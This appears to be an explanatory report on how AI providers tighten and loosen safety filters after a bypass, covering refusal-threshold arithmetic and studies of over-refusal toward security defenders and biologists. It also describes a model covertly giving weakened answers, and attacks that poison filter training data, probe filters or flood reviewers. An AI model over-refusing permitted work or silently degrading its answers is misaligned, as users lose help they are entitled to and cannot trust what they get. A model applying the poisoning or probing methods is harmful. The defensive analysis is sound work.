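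There is more evidence on cybersecurity. In Anthropic's test of harmful examples, the filters for Fable 5.1 reached the maximum score. That is reassuring, but the test can't show which of two filters is better if both reach that score. Anthropic also tested the model against an automated attacker, which could make up to 400 calls per session and received feedback whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

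Outside testers found few serious gaps. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal bypass or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, its testers obtained an exploit by combining the model's answers with those of a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it considered usable as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try 200 harmful or dual-use questions and obtained useful information on two, both dual-use.

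These results make a large loss of protection unlikely, at least on the kinds of task the testers tried. They don't measure how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use, so there is no matching figure for false negatives to compare with the 60% reduction in false positives.

### What ran automatically and what people decided

Blocking and fallback ran automatically before and after the withdrawal, while people made the decisions that affected every user. The President approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

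| Step | Who or what carried it out | What more automation could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bypass | Amazon's researchers | Probably little, since the requests resembled ordinary defensive work |
| Judge its severity | Anthropic, officials and outside experts, who disagreed | Faster comparison with weaker models, but no agreement on how much risk to accept |
| Withdraw the models | US officials gave the order and Anthropic complied | A narrower emergency block might have come first |
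| Retrain the filter | Anthropic's staff and software, working with the government | Possibly hours instead of days |
| Block the technique after 1 July | The retrained filter | Nothing, as this was already automatic |
| Lift the order | The Commerce Department | Nothing directly |
| Loosen the safeguards | Staff changed the rules and retrained the filters | Quicker measurement of false alarms |

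Faster retraining alone would probably not have kept Fable 5 online. Even Sangfor's largely automated system needs about 16 hours for an ordinary round, and Anthropic says officials allowed 90 minutes. A lower threshold takes effect within minutes, so Anthropic could have used one to make the disputed behaviour harder to obtain while people argued about its severity. More programmers would have lost legitimate answers in the meantime. It is also unclear whether officials would have accepted this. The remark about fixing the problem or pausing access suggests they might have, but the National Security Agency's earlier pressure for controls suggests otherwise.

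Retraining speed could have mattered more during the 18 days before the government lifted the order. Anthropic doesn't say when the new filter was ready, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time went to engineering and how much to negotiation. If the filter was ready in the first week, faster training would have saved users almost no time.

An automatic rule could also have made the outcome worse. A system that withdrew a model after every confirmed bypass would have taken Fable 5 offline sooner, because of a finding that much weaker models could reproduce. On 12 June, before it began drafting its severity scale, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

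Comparing the model with weaker ones is the easiest part of that judgement to automate, because it mostly means giving several models the same task and checking the results. Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of the withdrawal, but its argument did not persuade officials. Officials might have given the result more weight if the government's own testers had produced it.

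## Why does tightening block legitimate users?

Anthropic expected its July filter for Fable 5 to interrupt more harmless programming work, and released it anyway. A provider can reasonably make that choice if answering one attacker does far more damage than turning away one programmer. How strict the filter should be depends on the ratio between those two harms.

### The blocking rule

Call the probability that a request is harmful p, the cost of answering a harmful request C_miss, and the cost of blocking a harmless one C_block. Answering has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, because it does damage only if the request was harmless. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

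p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block,

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If letting a harmful request through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Among the people it blocks just above that cut-off, about 99 in 100 mean no harm.

Suppose the technician's question about her own routers has a 0.3% chance of being harmful, so the service answers it. Then a tester shows that the router bypass also works on hospital equipment, and the provider raises its estimate of C_miss from 99 to 999. The cut-off falls to 0.1% and the service blocks the technician, although her question hasn't changed. The table applies the rule to this situation and two others, using invented costs.

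| Situation | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of a miss | Block above this probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bypass | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| After the bypass | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| After the bypass, with fallback to a weaker model | 0.2 | 999 | 0.02% |
| Attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere | 1 | 9 | 10% |

Fallback makes each wrong block less harmful, which justifies flagging more people. The last row shows how much a comparison with weaker models can change the cut-off.

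A filter's score is not the same as p, the probability that a request is harmful. If a score of 80 meant an 80% chance of harm, a threshold of 80 would make sense only if wrongly blocking a request were four times as bad as missing a harmful one. Because attacks are rare, even a high score may correspond to a small probability, so a provider has to estimate from labelled traffic how often requests with a given score turn out to be harmful.

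A bypass can also raise p. If forty accounts use the same wording overnight, the next request with that wording is more likely to be an attack, and the provider should block it even if the cut-off stays the same. The higher p affects only requests that resemble the bypass, whereas a higher C_miss lowers the cut-off for the whole subject.

#### From 0.05% to 0.5%

A service that handles ten million requests a day wrongly blocks about 5,000 of them at a false positive rate of 0.05%, and about 50,000 at 0.5%. If the stricter setting catches 90 more attacks a day, the provider blocks 500 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops. That is worthwhile if a missed attack does 999 times as much harm as a wrong block, but not if it does 99 times as much. The decision depends almost entirely on an estimate of relative harm that outsiders can't check.

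Users are also more likely to be wrongly blocked during a long session than the rate per request suggests. If errors are independent, a programming session of 100 requests has a 5% chance of at least one wrong block at an error rate of 0.05%, and a 39% chance at 0.5%. In practice errors cluster, so some users are wrongly blocked constantly while others never are.

#### Whose costs count

The rule doesn't specify whose losses the provider should count. According to Anthropic's tests, the bypass of Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it gave little reason to think a missed attack would be more harmful to the public. But it showed that a miss could be very expensive for Anthropic, which lost its best product for nearly three weeks. A provider that counts such losses will block more than the public interest requires, particularly since its users suffer most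 of the harm from a wrong block. A provider can also block too little, because the victims of a cyberattack usually aren't its customers.

### Why providers accept the cost

Anthropic judged that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, so it blocked biology questions broadly at launch. When the harm from a missed misuse (C_miss) is that large, almost any biology question falls above the cut-off for blocking. The broad block let programmers use Fable 5 without waiting for a more precise filter, and biologists could still use the weaker fallback model.

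OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported at the model's February launch that OpenAI was reserving sensitive uses for vetted security professionals and delaying full access for outside software, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI calls the approach precautionary and notes that penetration testing and malware analysis can help both defenders and attackers. It warned users that its systems might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

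Both arguments are reasonable, but they rely on the companies' own assessments of what their models can do. They also justify a high total number of wrong blocks but leave out how those blocks are distributed.

### Who gets blocked

Suppose 2% of the ten million daily requests concern security, and these account for 45,000 of the 50,000 wrong blocks. The system would then block almost a quarter of harmless security requests, compared with about one in 2,000 of the others, even though the overall rate of wrong blocks would still be 0.5%.

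This concentration is hard to avoid because a filter processes words and code, while defenders and attackers often differ in what they do with the answer. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers also disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The problem is clearest for researchers who test AI safeguards, because their job is to write inputs that look like bypasses.

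#### Security staff

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The people making them were certainly defenders, because student teams in the competition protect live systems against professional attackers. The responses came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis. They refused no requests for log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacks.

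The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contained different requests, so part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. Keywords also don't explain most refusals. Simple classifiers that used keywords and statements of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, while those that used embeddings of the whole request predicted them well. The models apparently reacted to similarity with harmful requests, and legitimate questions about attacks are bound to be similar.

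Requests that said the work was authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than those that didn't (11.6%). When the researchers rewrote these requests without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself led to refusals, not just the sensitivity of what people asked for. That would make sense if attackers often make the same claim. Campbell and colleagues also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, but this is weak evidence because the paper's other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

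The study measures refusals by the models themselves, not by separate filters, and it counts vague or evasive answers as refusals. Its rates shouldn't be applied to current services. But attackers and defenders still use some of the same language, and this overlap affects filters as much as models.

#### Biologists

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models in May 2026 on requests for help with protein design. The researchers wrote 47 sets of three requests. Each set describes the same kind of task for three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or tightly regulated organism. They sent every request to each model five times, and three language models classified the answers.

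Refusal rates over the 141 requests ranged from under 1% to about 95%, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refusing the most. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, so Kimi must have refused more than four in five of those.

A low refusal rate isn't necessarily better. On 15 separate requests that any careful model should refuse, three of the most permissive models refused only about 1% of the time. The researchers therefore also subtracted each model's refusal rate on the human proteins from its rate on the most sensitive group. By this measure, Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the two groups, with a difference of 0.79 out of a possible 1, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at catching the sensitive requests. If a provider had tightened its controls and got that result, its users would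 have faced more refusals without any improvement in catching sensitive requests.

The score counts every refusal in the sensitive group as correct, even though those requests describe legitimate research. A vaccine developer would consider many of those refusals over-blocking. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they had met flat refusals on routine tasks, so they had a reason to look for this problem. They published their code and all but the 15 dangerous requests, so others can check the main results.

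Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic's models gave the same general policy reason. The researchers take this as a sign that the refusals came from the service customers use to access the models, not from the model's reasoning about each case. Retraining the model to be more helpful would do little to reduce refusals that come from the service.

#### Filters and models measured separately

For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of requests from public test collections to six current models in August 2026 and recorded blocks by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. One collection, OR-Bench-Hard, contains difficult requests that look unsafe but are supposed to be harmless. Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused 6.2%.

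The filter thus caused almost three quarters of the failures. OR-Bench-Hard consists of requests chosen because they are easily mistaken for harmful ones, so the 17.4% figure does not measure the rate in ordinary traffic, where Anthropic has measured rates far below 1% for some of its filters. The figure is closer to what someone would experience if their work consisted entirely of such requests.

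### When blocking a defender causes harm

So far C_block has covered only lost time and annoyance, but a blocked defender may also leave a security flaw open. Suppose one in 100 wrongly blocked defenders fails to repair a flaw that an attacker later uses, and that this does as much harm as a miss, which is 99. That adds about 1 to the average C_block for defenders, doubling it and raising the cut-off from 1% to about 2%. If one in ten failed, the cut-off would be close to 10%. A provider that ignores this harm will set its filter too strictly for the people best placed to prevent attacks.

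Campbell and colleagues add that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders in companies often can't. They expect the problem to grow as defence is automated, because a person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may fail without anyone noticing and leave the system exposed. Weidener and colleagues similarly say that one refusal can end a whole run of research software that chains many steps together.

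A software engineer described such a case in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026). He had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards interrupted the work. He switched to open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, fixed it and checked the fix.

This is one angry user's account, and the flaw was fixed. But the block moved him from a monitored service to a model that anyone can run without monitoring, and it gave no protection against an attacker willing to make the same switch.

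Providers offer verification programmes for such users. A verified security company is much less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous customer who claims to be a security company, so verification gives the provider information about p that the wording of a request can't supply. OpenAI directs developers with potentially high-risk cybersecurity work to its Trusted Access programme, where they can prove their identity. Anthropic runs a similar programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

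The engineer objected to Anthropic's terms because, by his account, applicants wait several working days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. These terms may be a minor burden for a security company, but they amount to a refusal for someone who needs to repair one flaw the same afternoon.

### Whether users know

A user who unknowingly gets a worse answer may rely on it, whereas a visible block lets them rephrase the question or go elsewhere. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 in February 2026, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days.

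In *Ask HN* (2026), a question on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying customer wrote that on 12 February he noticed the service had become slower and "different". He switched on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering his requests. He later wrote that it had happened again, although he had verified his identity. The log shows that a different model answered, but not why. The customer had no way to tell whether the cause was a false positive, a correct flag or a software fault.

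#### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic went further in June by deliberately hiding a safeguard. When users asked about building advanced AI models, Fable 5 gave weakened answers without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On a service with ten million daily requests, that would be 3,000 weakened answers a day.

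Critics responded within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his research in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led a project at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, objected that medical researchers who use AI would also suffer.

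Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. In a fuller statement, reposted by the forum user frb in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it explained why it had hidden the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers".

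The technical argument for hiding the safeguard has some force, because attackers learn from every visible block which wording failed, and the provider needs a wider safety margin to withstand repeated attempts. But the claim of few false positives was harder to check while the safeguard was hidden, since wrongly flagged users didn't know they had anything to report. Each mistake was also more harmful. A researcher who received a weakened answer might have drawn the wrong conclusion from an experiment, whereas an open refusal would only have caused a delay. This added harm raises C_block, and under the blocking rule a higher C_block means flagging fewer requests, which partly cancels the advantage of secrecy.

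### Do controls stay tight?

Providers may plausibly tighten controls more readily than they loosen them. When a control misses a harmful request, the result can be a victim, a news story or a call from the government, and people will ask who allowed it. Wrong blocks are spread over thousands of users, most of whom try something else without complaining. Nobody finds out what a blocked user would have done with the answer, so the evidence that the block was wrong never appears, and the provider's statistics may even count it as a success. An employee who restores an old threshold takes a personal risk for a benefit that nobody will trace back to the decision.

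No study discussed here measures this tendency, and the public record is mixed. Anthropic did loosen Fable 5's controls, cutting biology fallbacks in August and relaxing its cybersecurity rules in September. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, an influential researcher who had just joined Anthropic, also complained publicly that the launch safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". Weidener and colleagues observe that providers now compete by advertising lower rates of mistaken refusal, which gives them a commercial reason to keep measuring those rates.

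However, the government and Anthropic took Fable 5 away three days after its release, while users waited about two months for each of the later improvements. The gap is partly technical, because a provider can block a whole subject immediately but needs careful work to let the harmless part back in. Some delay would therefore occur even if everyone involved cared equally about blocking harmless use and allowing harmful use.

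Public announcements probably also make loosening look more common than it is, because companies have much more reason to publicise a drop in false positives than a stricter threshold. Unannounced tightening is hard to confirm. For example, *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a blog post from The AI Downside, claims that an unannounced update in late August made Google's Gemini app refuse harmless fiction and technical questions, but the post relies on user complaints and its claim remains unconfirmed.

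OpenAI's account checks come closest to a control that loosens by itself. In February, the company said it planned to replace most account-wide checks with checks on individual requests. GPT-5.6 still has account-wide checks, though they are milder than the earlier rerouting. OpenAI advises blocked security users to ask for a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details, but warns that rewording may not help.

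Those checks expire, but new activity that looks risky extends them. They will soon end for someone who asked a few odd questions one weekend. But a penetration tester sends the same kind of request every working day, so the checks can stay in place for as long as she has the job.

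## Can an attacker exploit the automatic response?

An attacker may be able to trigger account checks on somebody else, whereas the penetration tester whose checks never lapse triggers them on herself. Any automatic response has this weakness, because whoever can produce the trigger can partly choose the response.

OpenAI may cut off a whole organisation that builds on its models if the organisation doesn't supply a separate identifier for each end user. One hostile user could therefore put every other user's service at risk. OpenAI sends a warning email and usually allows seven days' grace, which gives the organisation a chance to find the culprit first.

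### What an attacker could gain

An attacker's simplest aim is to get other people blocked. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) showed in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* that attackers can exploit false positives to deny service. Their attacks made one filter, Llama Guard 3, block over 97% of legitimate requests, though they need access that an ordinary user lacks. If the provider also restricts accounts that often trip the filter, victims could have their accounts restricted as well as their requests blocked.

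An attacker can also try to poison the filter by planting misleading examples in its training data, so that it learns to miss certain harmful requests. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when planted examples made up 1% of a filter's training data, it missed 87% of harmful requests containing a feature the attacker had chosen, compared with 6% without them. The researchers attacked a reconstruction of Peng and colleagues' rapid response built on Llama Guard 4, so the result doesn't show how a provider's own system would fare. Proliferation, in which a language model writes variants of each observed bypass, can help an attacker. Here the model wrote about three variants of each, so 18 planted bypasses were enough to reach roughly 1% of a training set of 6,000.

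Visible blocks reveal information about where the limits are. The security company Mindgard, working with Lancaster University, needed only 40 prompts to detect whether a filter was present in each of 162 test configurations. Automatic tightening adds another clue. If a request that relies on a secret bypass works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the attacker learns that the provider has probably noticed the bypass and that it is time to switch to another.

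Finally, an attacker can flood human reviewers with alarms. The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "blinding". The attacker sends traffic that sets off many alarms at once and runs the real attack alongside it, hoping nobody notices the alarms it triggers. The guide is old, but the tactic depends on how much reviewers can read in a day, which has changed less than the technology.

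### Older systems with the same weakness

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. *Defending web applications against dictionary attacks* (Willison, 2004) pointed out that this lets a stranger lock out any user whose username they know. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, gives an example from eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's username. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that name, then place a bid that the locked-out victim couldn't answer. MITRE rates such attacks as likely and says they require little skill. It advises designers to consider how security features can be "made to turn on themselves".

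Systems that block suspicious network traffic have the same flaw when they trust a sender's address. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* warns administrators not to block addresses because of traffic whose origin is easy to forge. In its example, an attacker forges packets from every address belonging to AOL, a large internet provider at the time, and the system shuts out AOL's customers. The magazine recommends blocking a single packet or connection where possible, and blocking addresses only briefly.

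False reports work in a similar way on social platforms. If a platform hides an account after 20 complaints, 20 people, or one person with 20 accounts, can silence someone they dislike. An AI provider's engineers can test a reported bypass by running it, but a complaint that a particular customer is dangerous is much harder to check.

#### What carries over from password guidance

Security guidance accepts lockouts but recommends ways to limit the damage they can do. OWASP, a non-profit that advises web developers, recommends in its *Authentication Cheat Sheet* giving users another way into a locked account, such as the forgotten-password procedure. It also suggests delays that start at about a second and double after each failed login. A NIST security standard, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, explains that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because attackers could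 use them to deny service. OpenAI's account-wide checks are also temporary, but it cannot currently lift its blocks on individual end users.

Other parts of the guidance are harder to copy. For most login methods, NIST permits up to 100 consecutive failures before a service must disable the method, which makes it tedious for an attacker to lock somebody out. A service can allow this many because 100 guesses at a six-digit code have only a 0.01% chance of success. But if each bypass attempt had a 6.4% chance of getting past the filter, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

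NIST also recommends disregarding earlier failed attempts once the user logs in successfully, because the correct password is good evidence of who is logging in. An AI service has no comparable event, because a hundred harmless requests don't prove that the next one is harmless, and an attacker can easily send them. Identity verification comes closest, but most users haven't completed it.

### Limiting each account's influence

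A provider can make the trigger harder for an attacker to set off by counting independent accounts instead of events. Fifty flagged requests from one account may justify checks on that account, but they are weak grounds for lowering a threshold for everybody, because one person could have sent them all.

The same idea applies to training data. Suppose a provider collects 1,000 examples of a new bypass, and an attacker planted 50 of them from one account. The planted examples make up 5% of the data. If the other 950 come from 950 different accounts and the provider keeps one example per account, one planted example remains among 951, or about 0.1%. The table shows what happens when the attacker spreads the 50 examples over more accounts.

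| Attacker's accounts | Limit per account | Planted examples kept | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 | One example | 1 of 951 | 0.1% |
| 20 | One example | 20 of 970 | 2.1% |
| 50 | One example | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |

With 50 accounts, the attacker is back at 5%, and the limit has only forced them to open 49 more accounts. Huang and colleagues measured their 1% across a training set that was half harmless requests. If this provider also added one harmless request per example, about 20 accounts would be enough to reach 1%.

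Attackers can obtain far more identities than that. Casco's *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits*, a security vendor's blog post, cites an attack that used 91.3 million internet addresses for 107.9 million login attempts. A limit per address would have been useless, since each address made little more than one attempt on average. Casco and OWASP both recommend counting attempts against the targeted account instead. This works for passwords because every guess at a person's password has to go to that person's account. But poisoning targets a filter that all users share, so the provider can count only by sender, and the attacker controls the number of senders.

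The limit is therefore weak if accounts are cheap to open. To use invented prices, 20 accounts would cost an attacker $40 at $2 each, but $1,000 if each needed a payment card and a phone number that together cost $50. A provider might therefore accept training examples only from accounts with some history or a verified owner. However, attackers can steal or buy established accounts, and many real users of a new bypass may have signed up just after reading about it, so the provider would discard some of its best examples.

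#### Which accounts are independent?

Providers can look for signs that one person controls several accounts, such as shared payment details, similar network addresses or requests sent at the same moment. But the forty accounts that used the router bypass would show some of these signs, because their owners had read the same forum post and sent nearly identical requests overnight. Treating them as one source would mean mistaking a real outbreak for a single incident, but a provider that counts such accounts separately could be deceived by one attacker imitating an outbreak.

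The provider can stop the harm by blocking every request that matches the bypass, even before it knows whether one person or forty people sent them. The number of people matters when the provider considers measures that affect everyone else, such as a lower threshold or a retrained filter.

#### Small datasets

A limit per account helps least in the first hours, when the provider has few examples. One planted example added to the forty from the router bypass would make up 2.4% of the collected examples, or 1.2% of the training set after the provider adds an equal number of harmless requests. With twenty false accounts, an attacker could supply a third of the collected examples. The limit can help the attacker if most honest examples come from a few heavy users, because it discards their repeated examples but keeps one from every false account.

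If the only available example is planted, every variant comes from it. Any limit on an account's influence should therefore also cover variants of that account's examples.

### Screening the examples

Confirming that an observed bypass works isn't enough to keep out poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues required their planted bypasses to remain harmful requests that served their original goal, so that a rapid response system would accept them. Someone also has to inspect the input and what the language model produces from it.

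The researchers tested an automatic version of this inspection, in which another language model examined each example before proliferation. It missed 10.3% of the planted examples (24.1% of the hardest type) and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. At the average miss rate, about two of 18 planted examples would get through, so an attacker who wanted 18 in the training set would have to submit about 175. Neither this inspection nor a limit of one example per account is reliable alone, but together they would raise the number of accounts the attacker needs from 18 to about 175.

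Huang and colleagues also replaced the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist manipulation. They tested it against an attack meant to make the filter block harmless questions about professional law, and the rate of wrong blocks fell from 98% to 0%. This is the study's best defensive result, but it covers only one subject, and the researchers didn't adapt the attack to the new defence. They expect stronger attacks to succeed, citing other research that has broken the same model. They also suspect that a specialised model would write less useful variants. Even a model that resisted all manipulation would protect only this route into the training data, because planted examples still created a blind spot when the researchers added them directly.

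A person could also read a sample of the variants. If 54 of 3,000 are planted, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about an 84% chance of seeing at least one of them. Recognising it is harder, because proliferation sometimes produces odd or harmless variants even without an attacker, so a planted one may look like an ordinary mistake.

The researchers conclude that rapid response can't combine quick adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to manipulated training data. This is a reasonable warning about current designs, but their experiments don't establish that combining all three is impossible. The resistant model stopped one of their attacks completely, and they didn't measure how much speed or generalisation it lost.

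### A trusted set of labelled examples

Providers can also compare each retrained filter with the old one on a set of human-labelled requests that users can't add to. If the provider instead tests the new filter on part of the data it collected for training, the test may include examples an attacker planted in live traffic. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned filters reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out bypasses, some of them poisoned, before training stopped.

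A trusted set reveals damage only to the kinds of requests it contains. One poisoned filter in the study blocked every test question in one format, but less than 0.3% of the same questions in four other formats. A trusted set without that format would have revealed almost none of this damage. The provider can reduce this risk by including many subjects, languages and formats, and by adding harmless requests that resemble each new bypass, such as the technician's question about testing her own routers.

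Blind spots are harder to find with a trusted set. The filter may perform normally on every harmful request in the set and fail only on requests with a feature the attacker chose. The provider doesn't know that feature, so it can't easily include examples in the set. A trusted set therefore protects better against an attacker who wants legitimate users blocked than against one who wants harmful requests to get through. To catch those harmful requests, the provider still needs detection that doesn't rely on the filter, such as checks on the model's answers after it has given them.

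### Blocking at once and learning later

A provider can immediately block requests that match a detected bypass, but quarantine the examples for several days before training the filter on them. During that time, staff can find links between accounts, discover that someone paid with stolen cards, or see whether the same bypass turns up among unrelated users. If they find that an attacker planted an example, they can remove it before training.

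A temporarily lower threshold can stop most uses of the bypass during the delay, but the service then blocks questions from people like the technician for longer. A narrower temporary rule would affect fewer of these people, though attackers could get around it more easily.

Waiting before the filter learns from a new example does little to stop a patient attacker, who can open accounts months ahead and use them normally. An example that looks genuine on the first day may still look genuine on the fifth. Attackers can also exploit the immediate block, so it should cover as few people as possible and expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise, an attacker who wants a competitor's employees blocked can achieve that straight away, whatever the filter learns later.

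Per-account limits and a quarantine would be especially useful for self-training, which lacks a human confirmation step like Sangfor's. The quarantine should be short, though, because long gaps between updates can weaken self-training.

### Floods and visible blocks

Suppose reviewers can read 500 cases a day, and an attacker hides 20 real alarms among 10,000 false ones. If the reviewers choose cases at random, they will find about one of the 20. If software first combines the near-identical false alarms into 50 cases, the reviewers can read every case. The attacker can respond by varying the false alarms, which is easy with a language model, or by making the real attack resemble them. According to NIST's guide to intrusion detection, many systems recognise common flooding tools, alert an administrator and ignore the rest of the flood. An attack that resembles the flood would then get through,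 so reviewers should still sample a few alarms from each group.

The provider must also decide what happens to restricted accounts when the review queue is too long. If restrictions lapse without review, attackers can regain access by flooding the queue, but if restrictions stay until somebody reviews them, a flood keeps innocent users locked out. OWASP considers manual unlocking the most secure option for websites but notes that it takes up administrators' time. A provider could let mild restrictions lapse and reserve its reviewers for accounts linked to confirmed, serious harm.

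Providers can make probing harder by revealing less about each block. OWASP advises websites to show the same message for a wrong username, a wrong password and a locked account, though it concedes that vague messages may confuse legitimate users. The reaction to Fable 5's hidden safeguard shows how much users dislike not being told about a block at all. A provider can tell users that a safety filter stopped the request and name the broad subject, but withhold the filter's score and the words that raised it.

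Mindgard's result suggests that attackers would soon detect even a silent filter. Requiring extra checks after an account makes a set number of blocked attempts would probably slow attackers more than vague wording does, at least while new accounts are expensive.

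## How can an automatic change be tested, limited and reversed?

A protective change can do damage even when there is no attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new detection rule to the Windows computers it protects, and more than 8 million of them crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, made a change to protect its customers from a newly disclosed software flaw. The change caused failures lasting about 25 minutes for customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Cloudflare (2025) rules out a cyberattack as the cause.

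Both companies had a process for releasing software in stages, starting with a few machines. The changes that failed skipped this process and went through channels the companies had built for speed. An AI provider that tightens a filter within hours of a bypass is under the same pressure to move quickly.

### What went wrong at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released new versions of its software first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, but detection rules skipped these stages. For those rules, the company relied on an automatic validator, a stress test from March and the success of four earlier rules of the same type.

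CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule template that listed 21 inputs when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules and tests accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. One of the July rules checked for a specific value there, which made the software try to read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The validator missed the problem because it was also written for 21 inputs. The company withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, which prevented crashes on computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. By 29 July, about 99% were back online.

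Cloudflare's engineers were gradually rolling out a change that let the company's firewall read larger requests when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They switched the tool off with an emergency control for disabling faulty rules, and this second change went through a system that reaches every server within seconds. The control had worked before, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule, and doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The company declared an incident three minutes after the second change and reversed the change after 24 minutes.

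Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, also after a near-instant global change. InfoQ (2026) puts that outage at about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare was already building staged releases for such changes but hadn't finished. Its *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the work was complete. CrowdStrike now sends each rule to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, waiting after each. Customers can also choose when and where they take updates.

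These failures were easy to see, but a filter that starts refusing twice as many harmless questions keeps running normally. An AI provider therefore needs to measure refusals at each stage as well as watch for crashes. It can reverse a bad change more easily than CrowdStrike could, because its filters run on its own servers, where it can restore an old version without touching customers' computers.

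### From stored requests to every user

Suppose engineers have retrained a filter against the router bypass. They first replay stored requests, some harmful and some harmless, and compare the new filter's decisions with the old one's. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Uber does this for the filters on its customer-facing AI agents. A new version must meet set limits on three test collections, one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and one sampled from real traffic. Staff exclude the examples that prompted the change, their near-duplicates and variants from the same attack, so that the filter can't pass by matching examples it was tuned on.

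Replaying stored requests can show whether a change blocks too many legitimate requests for the unwanted ones it stops, before it affects any user. On Uber's benchmark, adding a list of forbidden kinds of request to the existing list of permitted ones cut the share of unwanted messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. Like any trusted set, the stored requests can't be used to test the change on subjects they don't cover, or for customers whose data the provider doesn't keep.

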